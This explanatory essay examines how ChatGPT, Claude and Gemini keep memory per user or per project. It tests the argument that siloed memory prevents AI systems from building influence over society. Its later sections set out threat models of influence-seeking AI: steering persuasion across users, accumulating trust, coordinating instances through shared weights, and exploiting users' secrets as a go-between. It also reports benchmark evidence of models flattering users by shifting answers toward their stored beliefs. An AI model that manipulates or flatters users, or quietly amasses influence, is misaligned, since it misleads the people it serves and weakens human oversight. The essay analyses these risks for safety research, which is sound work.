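# Per-user memory in AI assistants and influence across many users

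## How consumer assistants keep each user's memory apart, and the argument built on it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini converse in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out tasks for users. The first versions kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Since 2024 the companies have added memory features, which save details from one conversation and use them in later ones, so that users do not have to explain their circumstances again. In the consumer products each account has its own memory, so what ChatGPT has saved about one person does not appear in a stranger's chat.

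Privacy is the obvious reason for keeping users' memories apart, but the separation may also limit how much influence AI systems gain over a society. One model talks with millions of people, and some researchers fear that AI systems could gain a great deal of influence without anyone deciding that they should. If the copies of a model that serve different people cannot learn from one another's conversations, perhaps such influence cannot build up. The concern would then be workplace products, in which several colleagues' assistants draw on shared records. The argument is appealing, and much of it depends on facts about how memory features work.

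### The basic terms, with an example

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which announced the feature, gives the example of a parent who mentions in a chat that her toddler loves jellyfish. When she later asks for help with the child's birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish wearing a party hat.

The model behind both chats consists of weights, the trained numbers that turn input text into output text. Every user of that model gets answers from the same weights, which do not change when the parent mentions jellyfish. The company runs a separate copy of the model, called an instance, for each conversation or task. One instance handled the earlier chat, and another helps with the birthday card. Beyond its weights, the second instance has only its context, the text available to it while it answers: the parent's request, the conversation so far, and whatever else the company's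 software has added.

So some software had to save a note about the jellyfish between the two chats. A memory store is saved text or data that later instances can read. Its scope is the set of users, projects or channels whose instances may read or write it, which here is one parent's account. The parent is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the assistant acts. Memory is siloed when its scope is one user or one project.

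### How a remembered fact reaches a later chat

The software must first pick out the fact. In the original design of February 2024, users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. In April 2025 OpenAI extended the feature from this list of saved items to all of a user's past conversations. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" goes through a user's chat history and selects what seems useful, and a new architecture released in 2026 builds on it. The outlet reports OpenAI's figures, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but it is believable that ChatGPT is now more likely to recall a fact mentioned once in passing.

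According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's software saves individual topics during a conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can take account of it. An older version, which a small number of business customers still have, instead wrote a summary of a user's chats and refreshed it every 24 hours. Gemini uses the chats in a user's saved activity to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* calls "personalized insights".

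Most of what the software then stores is ordinary text. ChatGPT keeps a running summary that the user can open and correct, or a list of separate items for those who prefer the older system. Claude's settings page lists the topics it has saved. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave out details that the assistant can still use, and that the list of sources under an answer may omit some of what shaped that answer.

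When the parent opens a new chat, the software has to add the stored text to the new instance's context. In *PersistBench*, a test of how models handle long-term memories, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest arrangement, in which the software inserts the entire store at the top of every conversation. They infer from system prompts (the hidden text a company places before the user's words) that users have extracted that the major assistants usually work roughly like this. OpenAI describes a more selective method, which searches for relevant context when it is likely to improve the answer. Claude can also search old chats on request through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages that match the request and adds them to the context.

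Pulipaka and colleagues put the arrangement in symbols, and their notation shows exactly where the separation between users lies. Let $M_u = \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}$ be the memory store of user $u$, each $m$ being a short statement such as "has a toddler who loves jellyfish". Let $q$ be the user's new request. The software joins the two texts end to end, written $[M_u \,\|\, q]$, and the model with weights $\theta$ produces an answer $y$:

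$$y \sim f_\theta(\,\cdot \mid [M_u \,\|\, q]\,)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the answer is sampled from the model's probability distribution over answers, given that text. If the software retrieves only part of the store, a subset of $M_u$ replaces the full $M_u$.

The answer to a second user, $v$, depends on $\theta$, $M_v$ and $v$'s own request, if we count any files or search results the instance fetches as part of the request. It does not depend on $M_u$, so anything $u$ said could affect $v$'s answer only through one of those three terms. Siloed memory blocks the route through $M_v$, because the software fills that store only from $v$'s account. It does not block influence through the shared weights or the documents that $v$'s instance may read.

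Even when a memory store covers only one user, it can strongly affect the answers that user reads, and not always for the better. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 combinations of a memory store and a question, with an average of about ten memories per store. In 200 of these, the memories had nothing to do with the question, and the median model used them inappropriately in 53% of cases. In another 200, the store held beliefs or traits of the user that should not have changed the answer, and the median model shifted its answer toward them in 97% of cases. The researchers had searched for combinations that would cause models to fail, so the figures describe hard cases and are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

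### What each store covers

As of autumn 2026, the companies' help pages describe two kinds of boundary, one around each user and one around each project. A project is a workspace that groups related chats, files and instructions.

The firm boundary is the one around each user. In its memory FAQ for the Business plan, OpenAI states that memories belong to the individual account and do not transfer to other users, even within the same workspace. This shows how firm the boundary is, because colleagues have a better claim than most people to each other's background knowledge. OpenAI applied the same principle to GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that one person can build and many can use. When it announced memory in 2024, it said that each GPT would have its own memory and that builders would not have access to the memories from their users' chats.

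Companies separate a single user's projects from one another much less strictly than they separate users. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes two memory settings. Under default memory on the consumer plans, chats inside a project and the user's chats elsewhere can draw on each other. Under project-only memory, chats in the project can draw on one another and on the project's files, but not on the user's saved memories or outside chats, and outside chats cannot draw on them. Enterprise and Edu customers get a stricter default, in which project chats can use saved memories but chats inside and outside the project cannot draw on each other.

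Claude now keeps project memories less separate than it did at launch. When memory launched in September 2025, Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* promised a separate memory for each project and described those boundaries as "a safety guardrail". A year later, a project's chats use both the project's memory and the user's general memory, and chats outside the project can use the project's memory. Chats in one project still cannot read another project's memory directly. But a fact could presumably pass between two projects through a chat outside projects, which can read the first project's memory and save to the general memory that the second project's chats read. A user who wants the old separation must turn off a setting called "Use account memory". Searches of past chats made in one project still cover only that project.

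Google's counterpart is the notebook. According to Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*, a notebook keeps a user's sources, instructions and discussions and shares them with NotebookLM, a separate Google tool for working with documents.

All three companies also offer chats that are not saved to memory, though they differ on whether these chats can read existing memories. In ChatGPT, the user chooses before the first message whether a temporary chat is personalised. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a personalised chat can read existing memories, an unpersonalised one cannot, and neither writes new ones unless the user later saves the chat. Claude's incognito chats neither read nor write memory, although Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says they still receive the user's stated preferences and chosen styles. Google offers temporary chats for matters that a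 user does not want Gemini to remember or use for personalisation.

Memory has spread beyond chat. ChatGPT can draw on a user's uploaded files and on connected apps such as Gmail. Gemini can connect to Google Workspace (Gmail, Calendar, Drive), Google Photos, saved data from Search and Maps, and YouTube history. According to a Google help page from March 2026, these Gemini connections were available only to adult subscribers in the United States with personal accounts. Google began letting free users' Gemini chats draw on their earlier ones in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). By June, it had opened past chats and some connected apps to Gemini Live, the voice mode, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

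The companies differ in what they let their assistants save to memory. By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, and Anthropic does not let it save a few categories, such as government ID numbers, even when the user asks. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalise later ones.

Consumer assistants separate memory by who is asking, not by the people the information is about. Connected apps make this easy to see, because email is full of information about other people, and Google advertises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". One user's store may contain a good deal about a friend who has never used the product, and if that friend gets an assistant, it won't be able to read any of that information.

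### Where memory crosses from one person to another

The clearest exception is a shared login. Since memory follows the account, household members or pairs of friends who share a login presumably share one memory too, because the software has no basis for treating them as separate users. A wife may therefore find her husband's running injury mentioned in her training plan. This is an inference from the account rule.

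The companies deliberately made shared projects an exception to keeping each user's memory separate. ChatGPT users on every plan, including the free one, can invite others into a project, where the assistant may draw on everyone's chats, the uploaded files and the project's instructions. OpenAI recommends this as a way to "pick up where others left off". Members with editing rights can change the instructions for everyone's chats there. The owner can also open the project to any logged-in user who has the link.

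OpenAI limits the size of shared ChatGPT projects and keeps their memory separate. An owner on the free plan can have 5 collaborators, one on Plus or Go 10, and one on Pro 100. Shared projects always use project-only memory, and users cannot change this setting. ChatGPT cannot bring a member's personal memories into the project, and chats outside it cannot refer to what happened inside. A person may own or join many shared projects, but the memory feature does not connect them. Information passes between them only when a person moves it, and OpenAI makes that fairly easy by letting members who leave copy their own chats into a new project.

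A shared project also shows that "siloed" can mean separated by group or separated by person. Its memory satisfies the definition because its scope is one project, but what one member tells ChatGPT on Monday can shape the answer another member gets on Tuesday. The project's memory is therefore pooled state, which is a lasting record, in a memory product or outside it, that carries information from work for one principal into work for another.

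Anthropic's *What are projects?* states that only members of Team and Enterprise plans, which are for organisations, can share a Claude project with other people, so consumers on the free, Pro, Max or Ultra plan cannot. According to Google's *Create a notebook in NotebookLM*, users can share their notebooks, which lets one person ask questions about sources that another has collected.

For a while ChatGPT also had group chats. TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally* put the limit at twenty people in one conversation with the assistant. Tech Edition (2025) reported that these chats neither used nor created personal memory, so participants shared only the conversation itself. OpenAI is now closing the feature down. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody can start or join a group chat since July 9, 2026, though existing ones remain readable and, outside the United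 Kingdom, usable for now.

An assistant can also help to write shared records without any memory feature. Gemini's users can build small web apps in a workspace called Canvas and publish them by link. Google warns that anyone with the public link can view and edit the data saved with such an app, and it sets no cap there like the one on ChatGPT's shared projects. Similarly, when Gemini edits a document that several people can open, all of them may see the change.

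### What the company can see

None of these rules prevents the company that runs the assistant from seeing a user's conversations. Google says that human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, which it detaches from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. It says it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Unreviewed chats stay in the user's activity for 18 months by default. Companies also keep temporary chats after the user can no longer see them. Google keeps them for 72 hours, OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, and Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default. In rare high-risk situations, OpenAI may also use limited context from earlier conversations for safety purposes, even if the user has turned memory off.

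OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* distinguishes memory, which determines how ChatGPT personalises its answers, from a setting named "Improve the model for everyone", which determines whether conversations may help train future models. A user can have either one on without the other. If the training setting is on, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as chats. Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can make the whole conversation available for training even when the setting is off. OpenAI may train on chats in a shared project only if the owner and every contributor have the setting on, and by default it does not train on content from its business plans.

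In the notation above, a company that trains on $u$'s chats changes $\theta$, and the new $\theta$ will serve $v$. Information has then passed between users in some form, but not as memory. If the parent's chat about the birthday card ends up in a training set, its effect will be one small adjustment among an enormous number, in a model released later, and nobody can look up the toddler in that model as they could in a memory store. If a reviewer at the company reads the chat, no other user's instance learns anything from it. How much the shared weights can do across many separate users is a large and separate question. The first step of the argument below requires only that the company can see chats from many users while the instances talking to those users cannot.

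### Where the worry about influence comes from

The concern that could make this important is older than memory features. In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), published an essay called *What Failure Looks Like*. He argued that training searches through many possible ways of behaving and favours those that score well. Some of these may be influence-seeking patterns, which are tendencies to gain and keep influence that nobody designed. Such a pattern could score very well, because being useful and seeming trustworthy is a good way to get more responsibility. It would show little sign of trouble as long as good behaviour helped it gain influence. Christiano feared that people would hand over more and more responsibility to systems containing such patterns, then find in a crisis that many of the systems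 failed together and that nobody could restore the old arrangements.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that people could lose influence over economies, states and cultures without any AI system seeking power or coordinating with another. They argue that these institutions have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Firms needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people leverage even where their formal rights were weak. As AI takes over more of the work, each institution has less reason to attend to what people want, and the change in one weakens the safeguards in the others. A long series of sensible decisions to use the cheaper or better machine would be enough to cause this.

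In both accounts, people end up losing a great deal of influence. Consumer assistants could plausibly play a part in either, since they advise many people on everything from birthday cards to careers. The accounts differ on whether anything aims at that outcome, which matters because the argument from separate memory is meant to counter the first kind of account, in which something does.

### The argument in five steps

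Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Consumer assistants keep memory siloed. An instance that serves one user cannot read what the software has stored for another.
2. Building influence over a society means acting on many people toward one end and adapting to the results.
3. Acting and adapting in that way needs pooled state.
4. Consumer assistants therefore cannot build influence over a society.
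5. Workplace products do pool state across the people who use them, and so they remove the limit.

Only step 1 can be largely settled from the companies' own documentation. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about influence, which help pages can't settle. Step 4 requires more than step 1 provides, because pooled state may be any lasting record, while step 1 covers only memory. Step 5 depends on how workplace memory actually works.

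The claim that an assistant cannot recall for one user what another has told it is true of strangers on all three assistants, but shared accounts and shared projects make it false for some pairs of users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe no consumer memory feature that lets an instance recall what an unrelated person told the assistant, and OpenAI expressly rules this out even for colleagues in a Business workspace. The largest group that ChatGPT's consumer plans allow is an owner with 100 collaborators, all of whom joined deliberately. Each group's memory is kept apart from the next, so there are a very large number of small pools. A pool of a hundred people is large enough for influence over a club or a campaign team, but it is tiny compared with the public that the argument is about.

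Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own descriptions of how their products should behave. Even if these describe the design accurately, a software fault or a successful attack could put one user's memories into another's context. The descriptions also go out of date quickly. Anthropic relaxed the boundary between a user's projects within about a year of presenting it as a safeguard, and OpenAI, while retiring group chats, wrote that it is still looking for ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative. So far no company has relaxed the boundary between unrelated users, and privacy gives them all a strong reason to keep it, regardless of any concern about influence.

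## Which kinds of influence need information pooled across users

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument describe influencing a society by acting on many people toward a single goal and adapting to the results, which requires a shared record. An assistant could also affect a society in other ways. Suppose a million people ask it which of two banks to use.

A model may slightly favor one bank over another, perhaps because its training text praised that bank more often. Some people who would have chosen the other bank then choose the favored one. Total influence is the sum of an AI system's effects on many people, whether or not anything is trying to produce that sum.

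Now suppose software compares the assistant's arguments with what users did next, and has the assistant repeat the arguments that won the most customers for the first bank. This is steered influence, which is influence on many people that is adjusted toward one goal based on results across those people.

Accumulated influence is influence already gained that makes further influence easier to gain, such as trust, permissions, money or dependence. For example, users who liked an assistant's advice may give the assistant access to their accounts, and it can then move their savings with much less persuasion.

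### Total influence adds up without any memory

Let the assistant's advice change the probability that user $i$ chooses the first bank by $b + e_i$. Here $b$ is the tendency that all users meet because they share one set of weights. The term $e_i$ covers whatever is particular to user $i$, including that user's memory store. It averages zero, has a standard deviation (typical spread) of $s$, and is independent from one user to the next. Across $N$ users the changes add up to

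$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N}(b + e_i), \qquad \text{mean}(S) = Nb, \qquad \text{sd}(S) = s\sqrt{N}.$$

With $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, $b = 0.001$ and $s = 0.05$, the particular part is about fifty times as large as the shared part for a typical user, so nobody reading their own chats would suspect a lean toward either bank. Over the million users, the shared part raises the expected number of people choosing the first bank by 1,000, while the total of the particular parts has a standard deviation of only 50, because they mostly cancel. With 100 users, the shared part would come to a tenth of one choice, and the particular part would be much larger. The shared part becomes larger above $(s/b)^2 = 2{,}500$ users.

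No instance in this calculation has access to what any other instance has said, and the result would be the same if every user had switched memory off. Personalisation would not weaken the effect much either. If memory doubled the variation in answers to $s = 0.1$, the standard deviation would rise to 100, but the expected shift would still be 1,000.

The shift would also be hard to notice from outside. If each person has roughly an even chance of choosing either bank, the number choosing a given bank will differ by chance between a million people with the assistant and a million without it. The standard deviation of that difference is about 700, so a gap of 1,000 could easily be luck.

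The assumption of independence matters more than memory does. If something like a news story that many instances read gave the $e_i$ a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the sum would rise from 50 to about 5,000. The total could then be several times larger than the shared tendency implies, in either direction, even though no memory store had passed anything between users.

A sum can also miss a real effect. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models often shift their answers toward beliefs recorded in a user's memory store. An assistant that did this for everyone might have a $b$ of zero on a political question and still push people who already disagree further apart. Siloed memory would cause that change in society, because each store would supply the belief the assistant reinforced.

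The diffuse account of disempowerment, in which nothing seeks power, requires only that the AI systems have enough influence in total. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists pressures that work inside one firm at a time. A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors have done so. It can copy an AI worker for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Regulation burdens human labour more than AI. Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. According to the paper, about 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If many separate firms replace their staff, people lose much of the income through which they now shape what the economy produces, even if no firm's AI has information about what another firm's AI is doing.

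This account does involve some accumulation, because Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to change policy and public opinion, and then to profit further. But the companies keep the money and the laws remain in force, so the loop would continue even if every assistant lost its memory. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as caused by many agents. The first half of Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* belongs here too. He fears that machine learning will make people much better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow catastrophe before any influence-seeking system appears.

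*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms proposed in gradual scenarios of diffuse influence, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. If that criticism succeeds, the scenarios fail for reasons unrelated to memory. Even so, step 2 is too narrow as a description of all influence over a society, and step 4 does not follow from it, since an assistant with perfectly separate memories can have a large total influence.

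### How much data steering takes

Step 2 is a fair description of steered influence, and the case for step 3 is strongest here because small differences in what persuades people take a great many trials to find. Suppose one message in favour of the first bank succeeds 52% of the time and another 50%. A tester accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference where there is none (in a two-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The standard formula for the number of trials of each message is

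$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

which gives about 9,800 when $p_1 = 0.52$ and $p_2 = 0.50$. The test takes 19,600 trials in all. An assistant that could learn from only one user, at ten trials a day, would need more than five years, and few people want to hear about banks ten times a day. A pooled record of a million users could finish in less than a day with a single trial from one user in fifty.

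Economists have studied the same contrast in ordinary products. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models firms that improve their products through across-user learning, which pools data from different customers, or within-user learning, which draws on repeated use by the same customer. Canadian Underwriter's *Data collection itself won't turn you into Spotify* (2020) gives everyday examples from Hagiu and Wright's work. Google Maps predicts a driver's journey better because it has traffic data from other drivers. The music service Pandora fitted its stations to each listener's taste but learned little across listeners. A consumer assistant's memory is similar to Pandora in this respect, because it may hold a lot of information about one user that is never used for another.

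Learning from one user's data can still detect large effects. If the two messages succeeded 60% and 50% of the time, the formula would give about 385 trials of each, which one user could supply in eleven weeks. The message that works best on average may also work poorly for a particular person, which could be learned only from that person's record.

An influence-seeker also wouldn't need a test this strict, because it could use whichever message was ahead. After 100 trials of each message, or 20 days, the 52% message would be ahead about 61% of the time. If the assistants of a million users then each followed their own user's record, the average success rate would be about 51.2%. Choosing at random gives 51% and a pooled record gives 52%, so the separate assistants would already have about a fifth of the benefit of pooling.

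This is not steered influence by the definition above, because each assistant responds only to results from its own user. But if every instance had the same aim because of the shared weights, the outcome would look much like steering, though it would develop more slowly. Siloed memory therefore mostly delays this kind of adaptation rather than preventing it.

How likely an AI is to have such an aim depends on how far ahead its goals extend. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses AIs that pursue reward or something close to it, including "return-on-the-action seekers", which optimise for a single action rather than a whole episode of a task. It suggests that these might be less likely to take over. They would also have little reason to spend weeks on trials whose benefit comes later.

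A stronger objection to step 3 is that training has already pooled a great deal of knowledge about persuasion. The training text presumably includes sales manuals, campaign research, psychology papers and many arguments that people won or lost. If that text shows which kinds of message tend to work, the model's weights carry the results of trials other people ran, and an instance can use those results with any user in its first conversation.

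This weakens step 3 considerably for general knowledge of what persuades people, but less for knowledge that goes out of date. Text written before a bank failed cannot show how customers will respond to an argument about safety the week after, and a model cannot learn from old text whether its own recent messages worked. A pooled record provides this information. Companies can also provide some of it by training later models on users' chats and ratings, but then each correction has to wait for a new model, and the company decides what the training rewards.

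### When separate instances need to communicate

Steering may also mean getting many people to act at the same time. Suppose a campaign needs at least 60 of its 100 volunteers to turn out on one day. Each volunteer is ready on any given day with probability 0.5, independently of the others and of earlier days. Each volunteer's assistant has information only about whether its own user is ready.

The assistants could all follow a rule that names a date in advance. The chance that 60 or more volunteers are ready on that date is

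$$\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{100} \approx 0.028,$$

so the campaign fails more than 97% of the time. A pooled count removes the gamble. The assistants report who is ready, and the campaign goes ahead on the first day that the count reaches 60. Such a day comes about once every 35 days on average, and the count shows which day it is.

*On Acting Together* (1990), a formal study of teams, supports this part of step 3. It argues that simultaneous actions count as joint action only if the team's members also know and care how the group effort is going, and it uses this requirement to predict when they will need to communicate.

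But a campaign can sometimes do without the count by recruiting more people. With 140 volunteers instead of 100, a campaign with a fixed date succeeds about 96% of the time. When people behave independently, the total is easier to predict in a large group, and an assistant can have millions of users. If a planner needs 10,000 people out of a million, and each has a 2% chance of being ready, the planner can set a date in advance and rely on enough of them being ready. Pooled information is most useful when the group is small, the expected turnout is close to the number needed, or a failed attempt would do serious damage.

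Team theory gives a more general answer. This branch of economics, which Marschak and Radner (1958) helped to develop in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*, concerns people who share a goal but know different things. *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) describes the problem they face. Each member must make certain decisions and knows some of the relevant facts, and everyone knows beforehand how probable the various facts are. The team must choose decision rules in advance that make the expected result for the whole team as good as possible, and each member's rule can use only what that member will know.

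Siloed instances of one model are in nearly this position if they share a goal. The weights act as a rule fixed in advance, and each instance applies it to the information it has.

In Arrow's own example, each manager knows how much of one resource they hold. They can put it into a joint product that needs equal amounts of every resource, or into a separate use of their own. Suppose there are two managers, and each is equally likely to hold any amount between 0 and 1. A unit of the joint product is worth 1, and a unit of either resource is worth 0.3 in its separate use. Arrow's method gives the best rule that needs no communication: each manager puts up to 0.4 into the joint product and uses the rest separately. The table shows the team's expected payoff.

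| What the managers do | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Ignore the joint product | 0.300 |
| Follow the best fixed rule | 0.369 |
| Tell each other their stocks first | 0.433 |

With the fixed rule, the managers get about half of what they could gain from working together, and they need to communicate to get the other half. If each resource were worth 0.5 or more in its separate use, the managers would do best to skip the joint product, and neither would need the other's figures.

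Later work shows how the value of communication depends on the links between tasks. Dessein and Prat (2015), in *Attention in Organizations*, use a model in which each of $n$ agents tries to fit its action to local circumstances that only it can see, while the other agents try to match that action. Let $\phi$ be the cost of fitting local circumstances badly, $\beta$ the cost of failing to match, $p$ the chance that a message gets through, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of local circumstances. When the agents do the best they can, and $p$ is the same for all of them, the expected loss is

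$$\Gamma = n\,\frac{\phi\beta(n-1)(1-p)}{\phi+\beta(n-1)(1-p)}\,\sigma^2.$$

If the tasks do not depend on one another, $\beta = 0$ and the loss is zero however bad the communication is, because the team's payoff is a sum of separate parts and each agent can handle its own part. With 100 agents, $\phi = \beta = 1$ and no communication, the loss is $99\sigma^2$, almost as high as the $100\sigma^2$ lost if every agent ignored its local circumstances and took the standard action. Even fairly good communication, at $p = 0.9$, only reduces the loss to about $91\sigma^2$ when the tasks are this tightly linked.

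This holds even if the agents don't share a goal. In *Communication and Influence*, Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat (2011) give each agent its own payoff. An agent's best action is then a weighted average of what its own circumstances call for and what it expects the others to do. If the weights on the others are zero, the agent needs to know only its own circumstances.

Both models assume that one agent's circumstances provide no information about another's. That assumption fails for the choice between the two bank messages. Winning over one customer does not depend on winning over the next, so the total payoff is a sum of separate parts. Pooling still helps, because one customer's reaction is evidence of how others will react. Communication between instances can therefore be valuable when their actions depend on one another, as with the volunteers, or when they face the same unknown,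 as with the messages. It adds little when neither is true, for instance when a million assistants each help one person plan a holiday.

Dessein and Prat also compare communication with standard operating procedures, the instructions a headquarters gives everyone in advance. The better one is, the less the other adds. Communication is worth more when agents hold local information that the procedures leave out, or when conditions change fast enough to make the procedures obsolete. Training works much like a standard operating procedure for an AI system's instances. If this comparison is fair, separate memory limits the system most when events move faster than its developer can retrain it, and least when a rule learned in training is already good enough.

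Shared weights may also help when the copies' efforts reinforce each other. *How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?* (Prat, 1998) shows that it is best to hire agents who are all of one type when each agent's efforts make the others' efforts more worthwhile. The result does not carry over directly to copies of one model, because an agent's type in Prat's model determines what information it receives, and siloed memories give the copies different information.

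### Separate stocks of trust, and the go-between

An assistant can build up influence with one person without learning anything about anyone else. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) describes within-user learning as a loop in which more data makes the product better for a given user, who then uses it more and provides more data. A user who began by asking about banks may, a year later, let the assistant read her email and pay her bills. Siloed memory makes this easier because an assistant that remembers her circumstances is more useful to her.

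What it gains from her has a ceiling, because she has only so much money, time and authority to hand over. A simple formula for trust that rises quickly at first and then levels off is

$$T_i(t) = K(1 - e^{-rt}),$$

where $K$ is the ceiling and $r$ the speed of growth. However long they use it, $N$ users can never contribute more than $NK$. That may be an enormous total, but it grows only in proportion to the number of users, and trust earned from one does not raise the ceiling for another. A good reputation does help with new users, who hear about the assistant from friends or the press, but it reaches them through people and publications, and an instance does not need to have remembered anything.

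To act as a go-between, an assistant must be able to use what it learns from one person in dealing with another. Trust built separately with each user does not allow this. Suppose a man tells his assistant that he must sell his flat by Friday, and a woman tells hers that she has given notice on her current home and asks what to offer for the flat. An assistant that remembered both conversations could advise the woman to wait until Thursday and bid low, or tell the man that she has given notice. With separate memory for each user, each instance may give excellent advice, but neither can use the other person's secret.

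Sociologists have studied human go-betweens for decades. Kwon et al. (2020), in *Network Brokerage*, trace the idea to Georg Simmel's account of third-party influence. Ronald Burt calls a gap between people or groups who are not in contact a structural hole. Information eventually crosses most of these gaps, but Burt argues that go-betweens benefit from hearing it earlier or from more sides than others do, and from having some control over how it spreads. Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, found that managers at a large American electronics company whose contacts spanned such gaps had a disproportionate share of the high pay, good evaluations, promotions and good ideas. They were also more likely to express their ideas and less likely to have them dismissed. These findings are correlations, and may arise because able people are better at making contacts across a company.

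A go-between's opportunities can grow faster than its number of contacts. Among $N$ people there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, or 4,950 for 100 people and about 500 billion for a million. If only one pair in a thousand offers anything worth arranging, about one person in ten in the group of 100 would belong to a useful pair. In the group of a million, each person would belong to about a thousand, far more than anyone could act on. The number of pairs therefore overstates what a go-between could gain, but it shows why access to many people's affairs together is worth more than the same access to each person separately.

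Burt's later research complicates the comparison with AI. According to Chicago Booth's *Neighbor Networks*, researchers had presumed that the advantage came from information received from different contacts. If so, people should also benefit from having well-connected colleagues, who could pass the information on. Burt came to link the advantage instead to skills that managers gain from exposure to different ideas and behaviour, such as combining those ideas into new plans. An instance with fixed weights does not gain such skills from its conversations, although training on writing from many groups may already have given it some of them. The example of the flat does not depend on these skills, because the go-between's advantage there comes from the secret itself.

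Pooling data also does not automatically make a company or its AI impossible to dislodge. In Oxera's *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright warn that people often exaggerate how far learning from data locks customers in. A broker may well serve the people it connects, too. Kwon et al. note that researchers have described brokers who pursue their group's goals as well as brokers who pursue their own. For example, an assistant that reads two people's calendars to find a time when both are free combines their information for the benefit of both.

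### What an influence-seeking AI would need

The influence-seeking account requires both steered and accumulated influence. A pattern that seeks influence must gain and keep responsibility (accumulation) and favour whatever behaviour achieves this (steering). Total influence alone would not be enough, because a model could accidentally shift a million choices of bank without becoming better able to shift anything else.

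Separate memory would seriously hinder such an AI once people were using it. It could still win as much trust from each user as that user was willing to give. But it would learn slowly which approaches worked, could not time an action that depended on knowing accurately how many users were ready, and could not combine different people's secrets to use against them.

Per-user memory would do much less to block what the AI had learned before release. The training that produces the influence-seeking patterns Christiano describes compares results across a vast number of attempts, so it already uses pooled information, and every instance then receives the patterns through the weights. Redwood Research adds that influence-seekers are not easy to spot, and that developers who train away the more noticeable kinds of fitness-seeker risk being left with kinds that are harder to remove.

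The crisis at the end of Christiano's account, in which many systems fail together, would not need a pooled record either. A public event that every instance can read about can synchronize the failures, just as a date fixed in advance can. If each of a million instances had an independent 1% chance of failing in response, about 10,000 would fail, give or take 100. Since they all run on the same weights, their responses would probably be correlated, so the number could be far higher or far lower.

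## What separate memories with one shared model can already do

The example of the two banks used invented numbers. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much conversations with real models change what people believe, write and give to charity, and OpenAI has described how it accidentally made ChatGPT flatter its users for a few days. None of these effects required sharing memory between users, so they provide a fair test of step 4, the claim that consumer assistants cannot build influence over a society.

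### What an assistant gains from remembering one person

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user and the facts don't warrant it. PersistBench reports the highest rates of sycophancy, with a median failure rate of 97% on cases about users' stored beliefs.

Pulipaka and colleagues found those cases by automated search. One model proposed a memory store and a question, three others answered, and another scored how badly the memories had distorted the answers. The software then varied the cases with the most distortion and tested the new versions. The researchers kept cases that also made models outside the search fail, and human reviewers checked them for realism. A case counted as a failure if any one of three answers went wrong, so a 97% failure rate could mean that a single answer went wrong as little as 69% of the time, since $1-(1-0.69)^3 \approx 0.97$.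 The best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the cases, which could mean as little as 26% per answer. Failures fell substantially when the researchers switched the memories off, so the memories caused many of them.

A gentler test found much smaller effects. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to check. They sent the messages to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference. When a long conversation about maths and science separated the user's own profile from the message, the increase was only 2.4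 points.

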